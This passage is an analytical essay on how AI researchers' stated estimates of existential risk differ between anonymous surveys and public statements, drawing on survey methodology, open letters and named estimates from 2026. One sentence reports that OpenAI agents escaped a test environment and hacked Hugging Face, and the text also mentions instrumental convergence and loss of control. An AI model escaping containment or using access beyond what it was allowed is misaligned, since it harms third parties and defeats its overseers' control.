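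For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain that it was true and others were certain that it was false. Those who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported censoring themselves more. If these reports are accurate, the field could seem more united than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 professors believe a conclusion and 60 do not. If half of the believers keep quiet and everyone else speaks honestly, only a quarter of those speaking will support it.

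Almost all of the professors worried about social sanctions, and those with tenure reported as much fear as those without it, even of being fired. Yet most professors opposed punishing colleagues because of moral objections to their conclusions, and said they felt contempt for those who petitioned to have papers retracted on moral grounds. They may therefore have been afraid of a minority. Younger, female and more left-wing professors were generally more opposed to controversial research. The professors may also have overestimated how many colleagues would condemn them, which would be pluralistic ignorance. But a few determined critics could harm someone's career even if everybody knew how few they were.

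Some of the disagreement may come from the wording, which could lead two professors with similar views of the evidence to give very different answers. One conclusion was that transgender identity is *sometimes* the product of social influence. A professor who takes "sometimes" literally needs only a few cases to be certain that this is true, while another may reject it because she reads it as a claim about transgender people in general. Another conclusion was that gender bias is not the *most important* reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering. Someone could agree with that and still think bias matters a great deal.

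The reports of self-censorship are also hard to check, and Clark and colleagues did not compare them with what the professors had said in lectures, papers or conversations. People who hold an unpopular view may exaggerate how much they hold back, or may stay quiet for other reasons, such as working on a different subject. Part of the link between belief and self-censorship is to be expected, because a professor who rejects a taboo conclusion has little reason to hide that. The survey is good evidence that many professors feel afraid, and of which opinions they are afraid to express, but it does not show how much they would say if they weren't afraid.

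Answering that would require random assignment. Researchers couldn't easily impose this on the careers of senior academics or central bankers, but a survey of AI researchers could assign people to give named or anonymous answers. The Federal Reserve's transcripts are better evidence of how publicity affects experts over several years when their reputations depend on their advice. They suggest that publicity makes experts more cautious in open debate, but also leads them to prepare more and perhaps make better recommendations.

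## What have AI researchers said about risk in anonymous surveys?

No study appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers to give their views on risk either anonymously or under their own names, but several teams have surveyed them privately. The two largest surveys asked different questions, which may be why their results seem at first to disagree. In one, the typical respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5 percent. In the other, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

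### The AI Impacts survey

The 5 percent comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For the 2023 round, the team looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses between 5 and 24 October 2023, a response rate of 15 percent.

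The survey was confidential rather than anonymous, because people reached it through a private link in an email and could claim $50 for responding. The email said that the organisers would anonymise the results.

Almost all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, they were randomly assigned one of three versions. The basic version was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version covered only catastrophes due to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third covered only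 the next 100 years.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

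The median was twice as high on the version about losing control of AI as on the basic version. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause should not be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The medians exaggerate the difference in answers, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Forty-seven percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more on the basic version and 51 percent did on the version about control, which was just enough to move the median from 5 to 10. Different people answered the two versions, and chance could plausibly explain a difference of four points.

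Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

The 2022 round ran from 12 June to 3 August, before the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. It covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17 percent. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, while the median stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016. The change in venues probably doesn't explain the fall, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML answered much like the rest. If researchers had simply been repeating the public mood, their estimates would probably have risen.

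### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked a broader group a different kind of question. They collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before publication. They randomly selected 99,516 of the 165,226 authors and invited them by email, without offering payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

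This group included scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. A quarter of respondents said their jobs did not mostly involve AI, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations. In describing their methods, O'Donovan and colleagues mention a consent form and an ethics review, but not what they told respondents about anonymity.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 of them who had also ticked "yes" on the consent form, or 4.3 percent of those invited. The organisers of the 2023 AI Impacts survey received completed surveys from 13 percent of all the addresses they wrote to.

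The 3 percent comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent).

The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, and some of those respondents may have meant the same loss of control that AI Impacts asked about. Even if all of them did, the two categories combined would come to no more than about 7 percent.

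### Ranking a worry and estimating a risk

The 3 percent is a share of people, while the 5 percent is the probability a typical respondent gave.

| Respondent | Probability of an existential catastrophe | Greatest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Hype |
| 2 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 3 | 1% | Jobs |
| 4 | 3% | Privacy |
| 5 | 5% | Malicious use |
| 6 | 5% | Bias |
| 7 | 5% | Misinformation |
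| 8 (Ruth) | 10% | Malicious use |
| 9 | 20% | Concentration of power |
| 10 | 40% | Existential risk |

The median probability is 5 percent, and only one of the ten respondents names existential risk. If that respondent had written "jobs" instead, nobody would have named it, and the median would still be 5 percent. The ninth respondent thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-five chance, but she worries more about the concentration of power because she believes it is already happening. Another respondent, Ruth, might find a 10 percent risk of extinction appalling and still expect criminals to do harm with AI much sooner. Because each can give only one worry, neither can also mention the catastrophe.

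Grace and colleagues found a similar ordering when they asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six percent said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals ranked seventh.

Neither number shows whether researchers are worried about existential risk. A member of the UCL team described its results for Responsible AI UK under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, but a question about people's greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else. A median of 5 percent doesn't show that researchers are worried either, since Ruth gave twice that figure and told a conference that the risk was not worth worrying about. The NLP metasurvey measured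 something different, and found that 36 percent of researchers considered a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible.

Researchers in both surveys were divided over how fast AI should progress. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Yet Tech Brew (2025), which covered an earlier release of the results, reported that about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent were in favour. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. In the same survey, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

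### Does the question plant the worry?

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he criticised the questions for taking the perspective of people preoccupied with existential risk, and argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

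O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to many of its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She notes that the team asked about extinction in four ways and got medians of 5 or 10 percent each time. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She agrees that forecasts are unreliable, but argues that any policy on AI is a bet on someone's guess about the future. She adds that people have often said nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that even rough guesses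 can show this to be false.

The complaint about variety seems too harsh. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers as well as the medians, and 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The reply to Dietterich is less complete. All four wordings mention human extinction, so their agreement doesn't show how people would have answered a question that didn't mention it. The UCL question left it out but also asked for something other than a probability, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show whether mentioning extinction affects the answers.

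Small changes in wording affect how researchers answer other questions. Some respondents were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of surpassing people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked for the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years.

The most dramatic example for existential risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work with college graduates. According to Grace and colleagues, participants who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates of the risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than other people's. If the same applied to AI researchers, an answer of "5 percent" might mean something closer to one in ten million. AI Impacts replies that people who meant a tiny number but felt obliged to enter a whole number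 would choose 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5. It also replies that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the others. Both replies are reasonable, but a direct test on AI researchers would be better.

AI Impacts also concedes that because the questions covered "disempowerment" as well as extinction, nobody knows how much of the 5 percent respondents assigned to extinction. Some respondents described other disasters in their written comments. Reporting the result as a "5 percent chance of extinction" therefore overstates what researchers said.

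### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the median risk estimate could be too high even if every answer was honest.

The organisers tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. They sent several reminders and paid everyone who took part, because payment had raised the response rate in a pilot. Ninety-five percent of those who answered any questions reached the end of the survey, so the questions about extinction can't have driven many people away.

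Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered no questions. AI Impacts notes that they could have seen at most three pages and that only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for other reasons. Still, if all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, the share of respondents giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 percent to about 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent.

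The much larger group who never opened the survey matters more. With a response rate of 15 percent, the median for everyone invited would be at least 5 percent only if at least

(50 − 0.15 × 58) / 0.85 ≈ 49

percent of non-respondents would have given 5 percent or more. Among respondents, the figure was 58 percent. Non-respondents would therefore not have to be very different for the true median to be lower, perhaps 2 or 3 percent.

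The best evidence against a large bias of this kind comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Grace's team asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. These people had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk. But some of them may not have held their estimates firmly, since the option "very little" came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this".

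The groups that replied less often leaned in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only twelve did, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions. They expected such research to lead to advocacy for slowing AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and they wanted to prevent this.

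AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for its lower response rate and for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure bias from non-response. The criticism is fair, but a lower response rate does not show in which direction the result is biased. Researchers who worry about extinction might have been especially eager to answer a survey about AI, or they might have ignored one from a university department that studies science and society.

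### Smaller surveys and narrower groups

The estimates vary far more with the choice of respondents than with the wording of the AI Impacts questions.

| Group | When asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at ICML and NeurIPS | 2019 | Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2% |
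| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Extinction or similar | 5% |
| Attendees of an AI safety summit | February 2026 | Existential catastrophe | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | By early 2026 | Extinction or similar | 40–60% |

The first three results are from earlier work that Grace and colleagues summarise. In the 2019 survey, 524 of the 2,652 researchers contacted responded. It offered the same five outcomes as AI Impacts did but found a median of 2 percent for the worst one. The superforecasters and AI experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where the question covered only extinction this century, so lower figures are expected.

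The summit brought together leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, many of whom had made a career of reducing that risk. The 25 percent is the median for the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published. The option to decline gave attendees a different kind of protection from anonymity, and those who declined may have held different views. Some attendees had also read memos written for the event before they answered. The result is useful for comparing this community with the wider field, but it is not a measure of what AI researchers in general believe.

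*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much answers can depend on who is asked, even when the question is nearly the same. The organisers adapted the basic AI Impacts question for people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried about it than most, but the slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

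In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", a much easier statement to accept than the claim that a catastrophe is likely. Only 21 percent had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, worried people may look for the arguments, or researchers may pick up both the vocabulary and the concern from the same friends.

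Another problem with the larger surveys is their age. By July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the UCL answers were two years old and the AI Impacts answers nearly three. Any difference between those surveys and recent public statements could be due to the passage of time as well as to people giving their names.

### Did anyone check for sensitivity bias?

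None of these surveys appears to have included a test for sensitivity bias. Grace and colleagues describe checks only on wording and participation. AI Impacts discusses whether the wish to please funders could have affected the survey, but not whether respondents adjusted their own answers. O'Donovan and colleagues mention no test for sensitivity bias when describing their methods.

When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A worried researcher who knew this might hesitate to voice concern for fear of seeming not to understand the field. The organisers could also have influenced respondents to express more concern. Someone who recognised AI Impacts might have estimated a higher risk because she thought the team hoped for that, and someone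 who noticed that the UCL team studied responsible innovation might have chosen a worry about society.

Grace tried different affiliations and logos on the 2022 invitations, but she reports only their effect on the response rate, which seemed small. Comparing the answers across these versions would have given some idea of whether people adjusted them to suit the organisers.

Seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes, and both academics and people in industry gave medians of at least 5 percent for existential risk. This is indirect evidence that junior researchers and company employees weren't lowering their answers out of fear, since one might expect that to make their answers lower than other people's. But they may have been more worried to begin with, in which case lowering their answers would have made them look like everyone else.

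The 2023 survey was large enough for a rough test. Suppose half of the 2,778 respondents had said directly whether they put the risk at 10 percent or more, and the other half had taken part in a list experiment with counts as variable as those in the professional society's survey. The standard error of the gap between the two halves would have been about 5 points, so the team would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 14 points. The team could have detected a gap of about 5 points by instead telling a random half that their answers would appear beside their names. But some people in that half would have closed the survey on reading this, and the most worried or the most dismissive might have been the most likely to do so.

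## What do AI researchers say about risk under their own names?

Since 2023, AI researchers have signed three widely reported statements about the dangers of advanced AI, and in September 2026 several employees of frontier AI companies also publicly gave their own estimates of the risk. These estimates are easier to compare with survey answers than signatures are, because a signature shows only that someone was willing to endorse a text somebody else wrote, perhaps for a reason the text doesn't mention.

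### What the signers agreed to

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by experts, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signers did not have to say how likely they thought extinction was, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent and thought that was far too high could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 percent.

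Signers of the October 2025 statement went much further and called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, gathered the signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and religious leaders. Since so many signers came from outside the field, the total is weak evidence of AI researchers' views.

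Experts who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* did not agree on what it called for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a comment reported by The Daily Beast, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Their reasons for signing may also have differed, since extinction appears only in the introduction to the statement, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete.

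The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) all worked for frontier AI companies, so their statement is the most useful one for judging what people in the industry will say publicly. They agreed that there was "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, but they asked only that the U.S. government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

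Seventy-six of the 1,171 signers added personal comments, which show how much people could disagree and still sign the same statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google began with a condition, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and asked for assurances about governance, safety and the public interest. In an anonymous survey, Gao and Weidinger might have given very different estimates of existential risk.

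A list of signers also doesn't show how many people had the chance to sign. An employee whose name is missing may have disagreed, disliked the wording, feared a reaction or never seen the statement. Those who signed may have felt pressure too. The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so signing may have been the safe choice for some of their staff.

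### Common knowledge

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave as his reason for signing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose Ruth's laboratory and a rival would each like to slow down, but only if the other does too. Each has heard through friends that the other is worried. But neither knows that the other has heard about its worry, so each may expect the other to keep racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to Ruth's laboratory, and the rival's values are the same with the roles reversed.

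| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Ruth's laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing down is better only if *q* exceeds two-thirds. A rumour that the rival is worried might raise *q* to only a half. If the heads of both laboratories sign the same public list, each can see the other's name and knows that the other can see hers, which may raise *q* above two-thirds.

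A published survey does this less well. It could make it common knowledge that half the field is worried, but Ruth's director needs to know about one particular rival. The organisers of the October 2025 statement had a similar purpose, and wrote that it "aims to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence.

It becomes common knowledge that certain people signed, but not that they meant it. A reader who thinks the companies are advertising their products will learn little about what the signers believe. Schulman's wording is also modest, since agreeing that coordination may be needed falls well short of promising to slow down if others do.

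Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that the companies' problem is mainly coordination. In an interview in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, he said that a company doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". In the table's terms, he seems to think that slowing down when the rival doesn't is worth much more than zero. If it were worth more than 2, Ruth's laboratory should slow down no matter what it expected the rival to do.

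### Named estimates in September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years working on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

Coxon also claimed that people in the field speak differently in public and in private. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. He was recounting what colleagues had told him, and he may have remembered the most alarming remarks best. His account is still direct evidence of a kind no survey offers, because it compares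 what the same people said in both settings.

Two senior Anthropic employees replied under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct about what people believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that concern generally rose with seniority. Marks was describing the companies, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey found little difference by seniority across the whole field.

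Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released videos of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, the DeepMind research scientist Neel Nanda said there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate, as Zeteo reported.

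These figures are at least as high as the medians of 5 and 10 percent in the anonymous AI Impacts surveys. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes Hubinger's figure as close to the survey's 10 percent for humanity losing control of AI. But Hubinger estimated only the chance that all humans die in the next ten years, while the survey question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment. He would presumably have given a higher number on the survey's question.

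Hubinger and Nanda also gave lower limits instead of exact estimates. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 12 percent and someone who thinks it is 60 percent can both truthfully say "at least 10 percent", so speakers can use a lower limit to sound worried without revealing how worried they are. If Coxon is right that senior people soften their language, giving a true but low limit is one way they could do it.

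Some critics suspect instead that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or to win favourable regulation. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, adds that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. It also cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. These are good reasons to think the concern is sincere, although people can also sincerely hold a belief they absorbed from their colleagues.

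Zeteo listed nine researchers, including Coxon, who had spoken out within 72 hours, and asked why they had taken so long. Six of them still worked for frontier AI companies. Coxon's post may have started the kind of cascade Kuran described. But some of the nine may have been expressing concern for years while reporters paid little attention. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) notes that some researchers had long warned of disaster. Others may have become more worried after July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare what each of the nine said in September with what they had said earlier, both publicly and privately.

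### Named sceptics

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before starting his own company, AMI Labs. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on badly designed test environments, and said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do".

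LeCun attributes the fear at AI companies largely to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members have long worried about AI, and says its adherents suffer from "paranoia". He doesn't see the warnings as a clever sales pitch, and called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In other words, he thinks people at the companies believe what they say because they belong to a group that believes it.

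Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, separates what people at the companies believe from whether they are right. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts Coxon's post as evidence of what may be common thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He complains that people who predict extinction have never convincingly explained how a very intelligent machine, even a power-seeking one, would kill every human. Marcus thinks many other risks from AI are real, so he would probably count as worried in a survey about AI in general.

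The new prominence of such warnings has not silenced LeCun or Marcus, but neither works at a company whose leaders have issued them, so their examples don't show how easy it would be for an Anthropic employee to say the same.

### Unnamed sources

Talking to reporters gives researchers a third way to express their views. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources who described debates about the two companies' most powerful internal models. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some people thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

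The reporter presumably knew who these sources were, so they had confidentiality rather than anonymity, and their words reached a large audience. They had some reason to want this protection. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

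Two dozen sources can establish that a debate took place, since anyone who attended a meeting can describe it and a reporter can check several accounts against one another. The sources can also show that strong concern exists beyond the handful of people who have posted about it, provided they are not those same people.

They cannot show how many employees share the concern. Suppose the two companies had 10,000 employees in total and only 5 percent were very worried. A reporter could still find two dozen people to interview among those 500, who would probably be more willing to talk than their calmer colleagues. If 80 percent were very worried, she might do the same number of interviews and write much the same article. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the companies, so fewer than two dozen were employees. The phrase "many employees" therefore reflects the sources' impression of what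 their colleagues believe, and groups can be badly wrong about such second-order beliefs.

The unnamed sources were not clearly more alarmed than people who gave their names. In September, Hubinger had publicly repeated a line from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The unnamed employees differed more in what they said about their bosses. They feared that executives would put profit before safety, while Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "trying its best". Some employees may find it easier to say publicly that AI could kill everyone than to say that their own managers are handling it badly. One exception is Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, who said in one of the Palisade videos that the companies were racing one another "kind of blindfolded".

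### An informal comparison from 2021

A survey from May 2021 comes closest to comparing private and public estimates. Rob Bensinger ran it while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied, and he removed their names before publishing the answers.

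Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical safety research and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. A commenter who kept a database of earlier estimates found that these answers were about the fourth highest of roughly 15. That surprised him, because many of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

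Some commenters suspected that people gave lower risk estimates in public. Bensinger suggested that researchers might call a risk unlikely but worth attention in order to sound like sober scientists, since calling it likely would make them sound like cranks. They might also fear causing a panic, or not want to spend time answering objections. Another commenter noticed after some conversations that he had given unusually low probabilities of very powerful AI arriving soon when he thought high ones would put people off.

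Bensinger also pointed out that public estimates could be low without anyone misreporting their beliefs, if optimists were more willing to publish a number. With so few published estimates, chance could matter too. If the first person to publish happened to be an optimist, other optimists might have felt encouraged to follow and pessimists might have held back.

Three earlier anonymised surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, which counts against all of these explanations. An organiser of one of them, a 2020 survey that had reached some of the same organisations, reported its results in the discussion. The table compares those results with the answers to Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people wanted.

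| | Bensinger's survey | The 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| Share from MIRI, among those who named an employer | 19% | 2% |
| How people answered | Any number | A list of 33 options, 14 of them below 10% |
| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

The 2020 survey covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse, so its figures should if anything have been higher than Bensinger's. Several things could explain why they were lower. A list full of small numbers may make small numbers seem normal, and Bensinger's respondents knew that he thought the risk was high. MIRI's five known respondents averaged 80 percent on his question, but without them the overall mean would still be about 35 percent.

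Two private surveys of overlapping groups therefore had medians 20 points apart. Wording and sampling cause so much variation that comparing Bensinger's results with a dozen or so earlier estimates can't show whether people give lower estimates under their own names. Bensinger had expected more private concern than he found. In 2017, he predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organisations would put a risk much like the one in his first question above 10 percent. In the survey, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organisations did.

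### Is concern held only in private?

By late 2026, AI researchers were admitting their concern in public as well as in private. More than a thousand employees had signed a warning about losing control of AI, and several had publicly put the risk at 10 percent or more. The claim that researchers admitted concern only in private may have been closer to the truth in 2021, when Bensinger's commenters worried about looking like cranks and no chief executive of a frontier AI company had signed a statement about extinction.

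Coxon's narrower claim, that many senior people are more frightened than they sound in the press, could still be true. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at the companies were worried, but not that anyone had softened a public statement. The July wording is quite compatible with Coxon's claim. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That goes further than the July signers' request for tools, but the two groups are different, and an employee who wanted development to stop could have signed the July statement because there was no stronger one to sign.

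Doubt about AI risk is harder to find than fear in researchers' public statements. An Anthropic researcher who privately thinks the risk is negligible has had no comparable open letter to sign, and reporters looking for alarmed insiders have little reason to call her. She may be silent because she is afraid to disagree with her colleagues, or just because the subject doesn't interest her enough to post about it.

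## Whose disapproval might AI researchers fear, and which way would it push them?

A researcher who says publicly that AI could kill everyone may impress one listener and annoy another. Under social reference theory, she has a reason to misstate her view only if she thinks some audience can learn it, dislikes it and can punish her or someone else for it. Ruth works for the head of her laboratory, but she also wants colleagues to respect her papers. She may apply for a grant from a foundation that funds AI safety research, and she might testify before legislators. These audiences probably don't all want to hear the same thing. There is good evidence that they can impose some penalties, but much less evidence about whether researchers change what they say to avoid them.

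### Employers

An employer can fire a researcher, and an AI company may also control equity worth far more than her salary. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that in the days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. The company's commercial prospects meant that their equity would be worth millions of dollars.

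Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an exit agreement with a *non-disparagement* clause, a promise not to criticise the company. After reporters revealed the terms, OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's equity back and would not enforce the clause. The clause covered criticism of OpenAI, not opinions about AI in general. A former employee could have put the risk of extinction from AI at 10 percent without breaking it, but adding that OpenAI was making things worse would probably have broken it.

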